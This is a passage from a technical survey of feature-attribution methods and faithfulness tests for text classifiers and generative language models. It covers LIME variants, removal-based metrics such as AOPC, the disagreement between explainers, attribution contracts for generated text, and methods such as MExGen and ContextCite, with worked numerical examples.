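where "do" means setting the features by hand and Z is the region of realistic inputs, which a separate classifier has to recognize. The compromise helps when correlations are loose enough to leave some realistic variation. In the example of two features that are always equal, it gives the same scores as respecting correlations, (0.25, 0.25), because only one realistic combination remains once either feature is known. No explainer restricted to realistic inputs could discover that the first model ignores x2.

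### Filling the gaps with fluent text

Words in a sentence are strongly correlated, so realistic replacements create the same difficulty in text. Pham and colleagues examined a method that replaces one word at a time with words predicted by BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, and averages the classifier's outputs. In a review that called a film a "stepping stone", BERT assigned "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the replacement was nearly always the original word and the word's score was close to zero. The score stayed near zero when the researchers randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times. They found no evidence that this method was better than deleting the word.

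LIME, which removes many words at once, identified important words better on one test when BERT filled the gaps. For this test, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring words from the classifier's training texts, retrained it and measured how far its accuracy fell. BERT's replacements did not improve LIME's agreement with the words that people had marked as important.

LIME-LLM, from Mihaila and colleagues in January 2026, uses a much stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to replace the masked words. For each explanation, it creates 20 masks and one text per mask, leaving the unmasked words unchanged. Claude has to choose words that preserve the classifier's label in half of the texts and words that push it toward a different label in the other half. LIME then fits its linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs as usual, weighting each text by its similarity to the original in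 both wording and meaning.

The researchers tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts that the classifiers had labeled correctly, 50 from each of three collections. They compared the method's word scores with the words people had marked as the reason for the label. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. LLiMe, an earlier method, has a language model paraphrase the text freely.

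| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three, but two problems weaken this evidence. LIME's scores on hateful posts and ungrammatical sentences are far below chance, and reversing its rankings would give 0.664 and 0.745, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. This suggests a problem with the signs of the scores in the comparison, rather than masks that carry no information. The more basic problem is that agreement with people's choices measures plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues present it as fidelity.

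The second model makes this confusion worse. Claude is given the label to preserve or change, and the method tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The altered texts therefore test ideas about language that Claude and the human annotators probably share. If a classifier relied on a header word like "Posting", a language model would probably not focus on that word when trying to change the label. The method could then miss the kind of fault that people most need explanations to find.

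The result also depends on which language model writes the altered texts. With the same classifiers and texts, the score on film reviews was 0.681 with Claude, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Some models may also refuse to write certain texts. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful posts, probably because of safety filters. Twenty altered texts are also few for a film-review sentence of about 20 words, because the surrogate has roughly as many weights to fit as examples.

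The words a language model changes to alter a classifier's answer can differ from the words that affect the classifier most. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five ways of rewriting a text so that a BERT classifier changes its answer. Language models wrote natural texts that often failed to change the answer, while older methods with access to the classifier's internals were effective. LIME-LLM records the classifier's output for each altered text, so a failed attempt is still a valid observation. But Claude chooses which alternatives are tested, and the scores describe only those. Withholding the label from Claude would remove one source of bias, but Claude would then tend to restore predictable words, as BERT did with "stepping".

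## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Someone who runs several explainers on the same output often gets conflicting answers and has to decide which to believe. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because LIME's regression weights and SHAP's Shapley values are not on the same scale. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

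Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

In the two-input network from the first section, leave-one-out and the basic LRP rule both rank x2 first, so their agreement at k = 1 is 1. The z-plus rule ranks x1 first, so its agreement with both is 0. The researchers compared six explainers on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed, across many kinds of model. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do.

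*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them more often, but explainers can agree and still be wrong. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule give identical explanations for any ReLU network without biases, which is no evidence that either is faithful. Choosing between explainers requires testing the explanations themselves.

### Removing inputs in order of their scores

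The most common tests use only the order in which an attribution ranks the inputs. A deletion curve shows how the target score changes as the tester removes inputs, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve shows how the score changes as the tester adds inputs to a blank input in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve are good results.

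Several of LRP's developers introduced a related measure in 2016, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is the average drop in the output over all the steps:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σi [f(x) − f(x without the first i inputs)]

Here N is the number of inputs and i runs from 1 to N. If the highest-scoring inputs are removed first, the result is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. If the lowest-scoring inputs are removed first, it is called sufficiency, and lower is better because the remaining inputs should be enough to maintain the output.

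Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, work through two small linear models:

A: 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4

B: 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

When every input is 1, both models output 1, and each input's exact contribution is its weight. The table shows the total drop in output after each removal when the inputs are ranked by these contributions.

| | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
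|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| A, lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B, highest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B, lowest first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but B's gets better scores on both measures because B relies mainly on one input.

Interactions between inputs also limit the possible scores. For the model

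0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4),

no ranking has a comprehensiveness above 0.6. If "and" replaces "or", the best ranking reaches 0.925. The "or" model also shows why deletion and insertion can favor different explainers. The fastest way to lower its output is to remove x1 and x2 first, because either one alone sustains the 0.7. The fastest way to raise it from zero is to add x1 and then x3, because x2 contributes nothing once x1 is present.

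| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| x1, x3, x2, x4 | 0.425 | 0.325 |

No ranking is best on both measures, so an explainer can score badly on one without being wrong. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes the same conflict in image tests, where methods that scored well on deletion scored badly on insertion and vice versa.

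Edin and colleagues then checked how much the limits vary in real language models. On very short Yelp reviews, they could try every order of removal. The best possible comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that compare such scores across models, including the one in which Hase and colleagues trained models on masked text.

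They therefore rescale each score so that 0 is the lowest value possible for that model and input, and 1 is the highest. For longer texts, they estimate the two limits with a beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. This takes about ten minutes for a 512-token text on BERT. The rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explainers. On a collection of news articles, the rank correlation between the old and new comprehensiveness results was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explainers. Comparisons of several explainers on one model, such as Achtibat and colleagues' tests of AttnLRP on LLaMA 2, are therefore mostly unaffected by this flaw.

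### What takes the place of a removed input

The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed part of the input. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Blacking out the most important part of a black cat may add evidence for "black cat" instead of removing it.

The test keeps the highest-scoring pixels and rebuilds the rest of the image with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic image content step by step. The new content could include another object of the class being explained, such as a second cat, so in roughly the last 5% of the steps the method also pushes the content away from that class. The tester replaces more and more pixels, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and records the classifier's confidence. Confidence should stay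 high for longer if the explainer has identified the right pixels.

The rebuilt images were more realistic than the usual masked ones. On ResNet-50, a detector of off-distribution images scored 0.90 at telling masked images from ordinary photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.69 for the rebuilt images. Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to compare eleven explainers, most of them based on gradients. The table shows how four of them ranked.

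| Explainer | Insertion | Deletion | Diffusion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative search attribution | 1st | 10th | 10th |
| Guided integrated gradients | 8th | 1st | 4th |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 5th | 9th | 1st |
| Integrated gradients | 7th | 2nd | 3rd |

These results show that the verdict depends on the test, but not that the diffusion test is right. Zhu and colleagues argue for it partly because confidence falls more smoothly as pixels disappear, but a wrong ranking of pixels can also produce a smooth curve. The push away from the class also follows the classifier's own gradient. People use the same method to make adversarial images, which fool a classifier with small changes, so some of the lost confidence may come from the push itself. Zhu and colleagues give a similar reason for not testing the lowest-scoring pixels on their own. The eleven methods did not include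 LRP, LIME or KernelSHAP.

### Retraining the model on what is left

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced such a test, remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019. The tester deletes the highest-scoring features from every training example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted features were important. They reported that many popular explainers did no better than choosing features at random. Pham and colleagues used this kind of test to compare versions of LIME.

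Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the fault lies mainly with the ROAR test. ROAR assumes that deleting the features a model used also deletes the information needed for the task. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal and the model uses only x1. A faithful explanation ranks x1 first, but when x1 is deleted, the retrained model can learn from x2 instead and lose no accuracy, so the explanation appears worthless.

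Negative scores cause a similar leak. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores remain. In one image labeled "kite", some of these features lay on the object, which could still be identified after 90% of the features had been removed. Softmax can produce negative scores even for features that support the class, because a feature that raises the logit for "kite" slightly but raises other logits more will lower the probability of "kite".

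Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features instead and testing how well a retrained model does with them. Their fastest version retrains only the final layer on a tenth of the data and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They tested the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and integrated gradients on three small image datasets. All three did worse than random deletion under ROAR, but integrated gradients consistently did best under the new tests.

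They take this as support for the new tests because theory favors integrated gradients, but this assumes part of what the tests are supposed to establish. When integrated gradients later did barely better than random on an image transformer, Cai and colleagues looked for the cause in integrated gradients, not in their test. Keeping features also does not fully solve the problem of duplicates. In the example above, if the whole model were retrained, an explanation that wrongly names x2 would preserve as much accuracy as the correct one. Retraining only the final layer helps because earlier layers that ignore x2 can't start using it.

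### Planting the answer

If researchers already know what a model relies on, they can check an explanation against that knowledge without removing any of the input. They can use a model simple enough to read, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME on sparse linear classifiers. They can also plant a cue in the training data, such as snow behind every wolf, or choose a task in which one part of the input should decide the answer, such as the subject in the verb-agreement test.

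Each way of obtaining a known answer to test an explainer against requires a different assumption. Results on readable models are useful only if the explainer works equally well on models that nobody can read. A planted cue is a valid test only if the model learned to use it, which researchers can check by adding and removing the cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. Planted cues also tend to be strong and simple, so an explainer that finds them may still fail when a model combines many weak clues. The assumption is hardest to check when researchers infer from the task which features the model should use, because the model may make correct predictions using other features.

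Krishna and colleagues point out that the correct explanation is rarely known for the models people want explained. But models whose correct explanation is known can also be used to check measures of faithfulness. Edin and colleagues' two linear models are an example. If a measure gives different scores to two perfect explanations, it cannot be measuring faithfulness alone.

### Tests for language models

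Most of these tests were developed for classifiers and transfer badly to autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. BERT was trained on text containing mask symbols, but models such as GPT-2 were not, so Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace important words with fluent text instead of masks.

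One test of faithfulness uses a second language model, the editor. An explainer first ranks the input words by how much they favored the original model's answer over its second choice. The editor then rewrites the top 10% of the words to try to switch the answer to the second choice. If that fails, it rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer words the editor has to rewrite to switch the answer, the more faithful the ranking.

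The texts rewritten by the three editors were much closer to ordinary language. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. When KernelSHAP chose which words to change and the model was an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, 98.5% of texts with mask symbols and 81.4% of texts with words erased were off-distribution, compared with 1.7% to 6.4% of the rewritten texts, depending on the editor.

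The table gives the average percentage of words that one editor had to rewrite in film-review sentences. One version of Gemma was fine-tuned for this task, and the other was the general instruction-tuned model.

| Explainer | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
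| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 |

KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were hardly better than random, and on news articles no explainer consistently beat random for the instruction-tuned model. The true differences may be larger, because a text whose answer never changed counted as 50%, which pushes all the averages toward 50%. Integrated gradients also used only five steps along its path, which may have made it less accurate. The editor may add further error if its edits change the answer by triggering a shortcut in the model that has nothing to do with the original words.

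Soft perturbation is a rival approach that uses the scores themselves and not only their order. The tester scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each one as the probability of keeping that token. Tokens that are not kept have their embeddings set to zero. The soft version of sufficiency is

(D0 − D) / D0, or zero if this is negative,

where D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and D0 is the distance when every embedding is zero. For soft comprehensiveness, the scores become probabilities of removal, and the result is D / D0.

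In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that these measures depend heavily on the average size of an explainer's scores. Larger scores keep more words in the sufficiency test and remove more words in the comprehensiveness test, so they can improve both results. The table shows the results for a Llama model on film reviews. Value zeroing is a perturbation method, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own explainer, combines gradients with attention.

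| Explainer | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Size of the gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each explainer's scores to a power chosen so that every explainer keeps the same expected share of words, and they repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, but they still beat several established methods on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM came first on comprehensiveness for both models, but its developers warn that it suits this kind of test better than tests based on ranking alone.

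The flaw casts doubt on earlier results. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) present an explainer that adds a small amount of noise to each token's embedding and records how far the probability of the output falls. They scored it by adding up the two uncorrected soft measures, and it beat nine other methods on average in all three tasks. Without the average size of each method's scores, it is hard to know how much of this lead came from better explanations.

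Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the highest-scoring half of the words in a prompt to a larger language model and asked it to guess the original model's output. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because a larger model that sees "LeBron James" and "sport" will guess "basketball" whether or not the original model relied on those words.

### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make random words the standard of comparison. Their method keeps the top 20% of the words and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

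(score with only these words − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

For example, suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. If the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and those words alone give 0.72, they preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%. The tester repeats this with 50 random two-word sets. If the explanation does better than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Masked or shortened texts are unnatural, but the random sets are unnatural in the same way, so the comparison partly cancels the effect.

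Basu and Chakraborty ran the test in two ways, by deleting the other words and by replacing them with passages from other texts in the collection. They applied it to attention weights and gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. Switching between deletion and replacement sometimes reversed the result. The inference task in the table is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

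| Model, task and explainer | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, inference, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

One recommendation is to report both win rates and treat a large gap between them as a sign of uncertainty. This is sensible, although two tests can agree because they share a weakness.

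In the deletion test, explanations did worse than random words more than half the time in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explainer. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, but in 16 of the 18 the explanations still beat random words between 40% and 50% of the time, so most were closer to uninformative than to systematically wrong. They tested LIME only on BERT. LIME was significantly better than random words for 11% of short film reviews, while the other three explainers were not significantly better for any. For long reviews, the gradient was significantly better for 57% and LIME for none.

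The inference collection includes the words that people marked as reasons for the correct answer. For three models, Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation's win rate with how much it overlapped with these words, and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. LIME-LLM did best on agreement with human rationales, but if this result holds more widely, such agreement cannot replace a faithfulness test.

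The correlation might be higher for models that do the task well, or for explainers other than attention and gradients. One of the three models, GPT-2, got only about a third of the inference questions right in a separate test of prompts, which is no better than guessing among three labels. A model that is guessing is unlikely to rely on the words that justify the right answer. Win rates for single texts are also noisy, which pushes correlations toward zero.

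### When the test resembles the explainer

Most of these tests score explanations by altering the input, which is also how LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out produce them. No explainer can score higher than leave-one-out on the first step of a deletion test that uses the same replacement, because leave-one-out ranks first the input whose removal lowers the output most. Edin and colleagues' beam search looks for the order with the highest possible comprehensiveness, so that order, presented as an explanation, would get a nearly perfect score. Edin and colleagues note that critics have argued such tests may measure how similar an explainer is to the test rather than how faithful it is.

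The choice of replacement values can also lower an explainer's score. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than random. The test filled missing features with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, whereas SHAP usually fills them with values from real data. This mismatch may partly explain the poor result.

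Resembling the test seems to give an explainer only a limited advantage, however. In the tests of Noiser, leave-one-out had the second-highest average on two of the three tasks, as the criticism would predict, but LIME did much worse than gradient times input on all three. When You and colleagues tested explainers on BERT, leave-one-out scored below LRP on the deletion test. In Edin and colleagues' tests on long Yelp reviews, the best explainer was DecompX, which works from the model's internal computations, as LRP does, and removes nothing. A good result on a removal test is stronger evidence for a method like DecompX or AttnLRP than for one that uses the same kind of removal to compute its scores.

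## What there is to explain in generated text

The tests for classifiers start from a single number, such as the logit for one class. A language model's answer has no such number, because the model predicts each token in turn. Before any explainer can run, someone has to decide which of these predictions to explain and what to hold fixed.

### Why "York"?

Suppose a prompt contains several documents and a question about where a company has its head office. One sentence in the documents gives the location, and the model generates the answer "New York". The table shows invented probabilities with and without that sentence.

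| | With the sentence | Without it | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.30 |
| "York" after "New" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "New York" | 0.76 | 0.072 | 2.36 |

Removing the sentence lowers the answer's probability from 76% to about 7%, so the sentence clearly produced the answer. But if the user asks only about "York" and holds "New" fixed, the sentence gets a score of 0.05 and seems irrelevant, because "York" is the obvious word after "New" whatever the documents contain. Explaining the whole answer avoids this mistake.

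The explanation changes again if the model's own earlier tokens can receive scores. Suppose that deleting "New" would cut the probability of "York" from 0.95 to 0.01, a drop of 4.55 in log probability. "New" would then dominate the explanation of "York", which is correct but does not help someone who wants to check the answer against the documents.

These scores also depend on which answer the system happened to pick. Let the model's only alternative to "New" be "Boston", with a probability of 0.20 when the sentence is present and 0.92 when it is not. If the system picks "Boston", the same sentence in the same prompt scores ln(0.20/0.92) = −1.53, so it counts as evidence against the answer. To describe the sentence's effect on everything the model might have written at this point, we can average the two scores, weighted by the probabilities with the sentence present:

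0.80 · 2.30 + 0.20 · (−1.53) = 1.54

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

All of these figures come from rescoring, which keeps the original response and recalculates its probability after a change to the prompt. The alternative is regenerating, which means letting the model write a new response to the changed prompt and comparing the two texts. In the example, the model would usually write "Boston". Nguyen treats rescoring and regenerating as answers to different questions, so a faithfulness test that regenerates the text can't properly judge scores that explain the original response.

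### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen's proposal is that anyone who publishes attribution scores for generated text should state five choices, which together make up an Attribution Contract. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the target score.
- Conditioning: what stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the input, but the explainer doesn't vary it.
- Output: the token, passage or intermediate state that the explanation is about.
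- Process: how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
- Eligible features: the parts that can receive scores.

For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three common contracts. The last column applies them to the example above.

| Contract | Output | Held fixed | Eligible features | Main result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "York" | Nothing | Prompt and earlier output | "New" dominates |
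| Prompt-conditioned | "York" | "New" | Prompt | Sentence scores 0.05 |
| Span-level | "New York" | "New York" | Prompt | Sentence scores 2.36 |

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a local next-token explanation as if it were about the prompt. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and an explainer attributes it mostly to the preceding words of the summary. This explanation doesn't show whether a misleading passage in the source document started the error, but a developer might conclude that the document played no part and try to fix how the model generates text.

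Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. Ignoring signs, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the other 36%. Holding the earlier output fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens were different.

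The choice of score also affects the rankings that integrated gradients produces. For the same token, rankings based on its logit and its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, and those based on its log-probability and its probability had a correlation of 0.47. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two probabilities is larger, but it can change the rankings because integrated gradients averages slopes along a path, and the logarithm changes how much each part of the path counts.

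The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and every result comes from integrated gradients, so the percentages may not hold for long responses or other explainers. The contract makes two explanations comparable and specifies which number a tester should recalculate and which parts of the input to disturb, but it doesn't make an explanation faithful.

In one experiment, the error of integrated gradients depended heavily on what was held fixed inside the network. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Integrated gradients should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. But as the input moves along the path between them, the model switches sub-networks and the output jumps, which gradients don't capture. With 200 steps along the path, the scores missed the true total by a median of 47%. When Nguyen fixed the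 choice of sub-networks to the one made for the actual input, the error fell to 17%. The drawback, as with CP-LRP's constant attention weights, is that the scores can no longer show why the model chose those sub-networks.

The rankings from the version with switching still beat random ones for 91% of tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. A method can therefore rank tokens usefully even when its scores don't add up, as AttnLRP also does.

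### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks or noise and refines the whole sequence over many steps. A model that starts with blanks may fill in "York" before "New". The key sentence would then have its large effect on "York", and "New" would be the obvious completion. Because no position is fixed as the next token, Nguyen defines three other contracts.

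State-level attribution explains one intermediate version of the text from the prompt and the earlier versions. Prompt-to-output attribution explains the finished text from the prompt alone, like the span-level contract above. Denoising-stage attribution asks which step settled the answer, for example when a model completing "The capital of France is" committed itself to "Paris". The score of a step is

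log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, with that step disturbed),

where x is the prompt and y the finished text. Testing such a score means disturbing the step and running the rest of the process to the end, because deleting words from the prompt would not test a claim about steps.

Nguyen's experiment on a diffusion model tests only whether the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the change in the model's output. The error generally shrank as the number of steps along the path grew, from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256 in one version of the model. A plausible explanation is that no choices switch along the path, because the model fixes the order in which it fills the blanks during generation and the explainer replays that order. But the diffusion model and the mixture of experts also differ in size, design and training. The experiment doesn't test how well any explainer identifies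 the decisive step.

### Turning a response into a number

LIME and SHAP need a number to track while they alter the input. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a method called MExGen that offers six ways to get one. If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen rescores the original response y and averages over its ℓ tokens:

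S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σt log p(yt | earlier response tokens, x)

In the "New York" example, removing the key sentence lowers this average by 1.18, half of the total drop of 2.36.

The other five ways need only text. The model writes a new response to the altered prompt, and a second model measures how close that response is to the original. Two of the measures compare numerical embeddings of the texts. Two use the probability that another language model would produce the original response given the new one, and the last estimates whether the original logically implies the new one. These measures make it possible to explain models that return only text, but the explanations depend on how the second model measures similarity. "The office is in New York" and "The office is in Boston" share most of their words and both name a city, so their embeddings may be close even though the answer has changed.

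The choice of measure makes a considerable difference. On news summaries, rankings based on the log-probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings from the text-based measures, while rankings from the two embedding measures correlated at 0.91 with each other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the log-probability when it is available, because explanations based on it did well even when they were evaluated with another measure.

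### Searching a long input

Documents create a second problem, because altering every word separately takes too many runs. MExGen searches from coarse to fine:

1. It divides the input into sentences or paragraphs and scores each one.
2. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 and selects the highest, up to a set number, provided that they exceed a threshold.
3. It splits the selected units into phrases or words and scores everything again, leaving the other units whole.

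For an article with 40 sentences of 25 words each, leaving out each word in turn takes 1,000 model runs on altered text. Leaving out each sentence in turn takes 40. If MExGen then splits three of those sentences into words, the second round takes 112 runs (37 sentences and 75 words), for a total of 152.

MExGen can compute the scores with leave-one-out or with restricted versions of LIME and SHAP. The LIME version, C-LIME, uses five or ten altered inputs per unit instead of thousands and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered texts closer to the original. The SHAP version, L-SHAP, evaluates only combinations of units near the one it is scoring.

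The researchers removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. A larger area is better, but values are comparable only within a row. PartitionSHAP is an existing version of SHAP for long texts.

| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, news summaries (XSUM) | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
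| Llama-3-8B, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a passage | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations tested. It also beat the rankings two language models gave when asked which parts of the input had mattered. But leave-one-out nearly matched the more elaborate methods, so most of the advantage probably comes from dividing the text into sensible units and searching it in stages. The test also favors MExGen because both remove text in the same way.

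The search can miss repeated information. If two sentences give the location of the head office, both get low leave-one-out scores and neither qualifies for closer inspection.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of ten news summaries to 88 people who worked with language models at a large technology company. They compared explanations based on the log-probability with explanations based on BERTScore, one of the embedding measures. 57% of participants thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose the other. More people also preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the deletion test. The researchers suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The study can't support this because it measured plausibility, not faithfulness, which the researchers list as a limitation.

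### A few passages out of many

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes long inputs manageable by assuming that only a few passages matter. Its method is close to LIME. It keeps or drops each sentence of the context at random, with equal probability, and calculates the probability p of the original response for each shortened context. It converts p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than p does. It then uses the lasso to fit a linear surrogate to these values, and the surrogate's weights are the scores.

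In the "New York" example, the key sentence raises p from 0.072 to 0.76. The converted value rises from −2.56 to 1.15, so if no other sentence mattered, this one would score about 3.7 before the lasso shrinks it.

A linear model with 98 unknown weights would normally need at least 98 examples. In one demonstration, ContextCite explained a statement about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences using only 32 examples, each a shortened version of the context. This worked because two sentences accounted for almost the entire effect, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences mattered in many other cases, including summaries and answers to questions. A response that draws a little from every page of a report would break the assumption that few sentences matter.

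Random removal also handles repetition better than leave-one-out. If either of two sentences is enough to produce an answer, dropping one matters only when the other is missing too, which happens half the time under random removal. An unpenalized fit over all combinations therefore gives each sentence half of the effect, instead of the zero that leave-one-out gives.

The researchers tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell after they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 shortened contexts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a search for sentences similar to the response. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly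 on Phi. These tests, too, remove text the same way the explainer does.

In a more practical test, the context contained hidden instructions that made the model give a response chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. This is useful for investigating an attack, although such an instruction is about as strong and isolated a cause as a context can contain.

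ContextCite can explain a whole generation, which is how Nguyen classifies it, but in the main experiments Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences and explained each one with the earlier sentences held fixed. The "York" problem can therefore recur between sentences. Suppose a response begins "The patient has pneumonia" and continues "She should take amoxicillin." An explanation of the second sentence may give little credit to the X-ray report behind the diagnosis, because the first sentence already states the diagnosis. A user who wants the source of the recommendation should explain both sentences together.

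### Adding curvature and attention

With access to a model's internals, an explainer can combine several kinds of evidence. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give each input token i the score

Mi · (β·Si + γ·Ki),

where β and γ are both 0.5 by default. Mi is a gate based on attention. It estimates how much information flows from token i to the position where the model predicts the target, and the gates of all tokens add up to 1. Si measures curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the target's log-probability changes as the token's embedding changes. Ki is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

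Every part of this formula is positive or zero, so HETA can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. The KL part doesn't depend on which answer the model gave. If we treat the key sentence in the "New York" example as one unit, its KL divergence is 1.54 whether the response begins with "New" or "Boston", although the sentence supports one and opposes the other.

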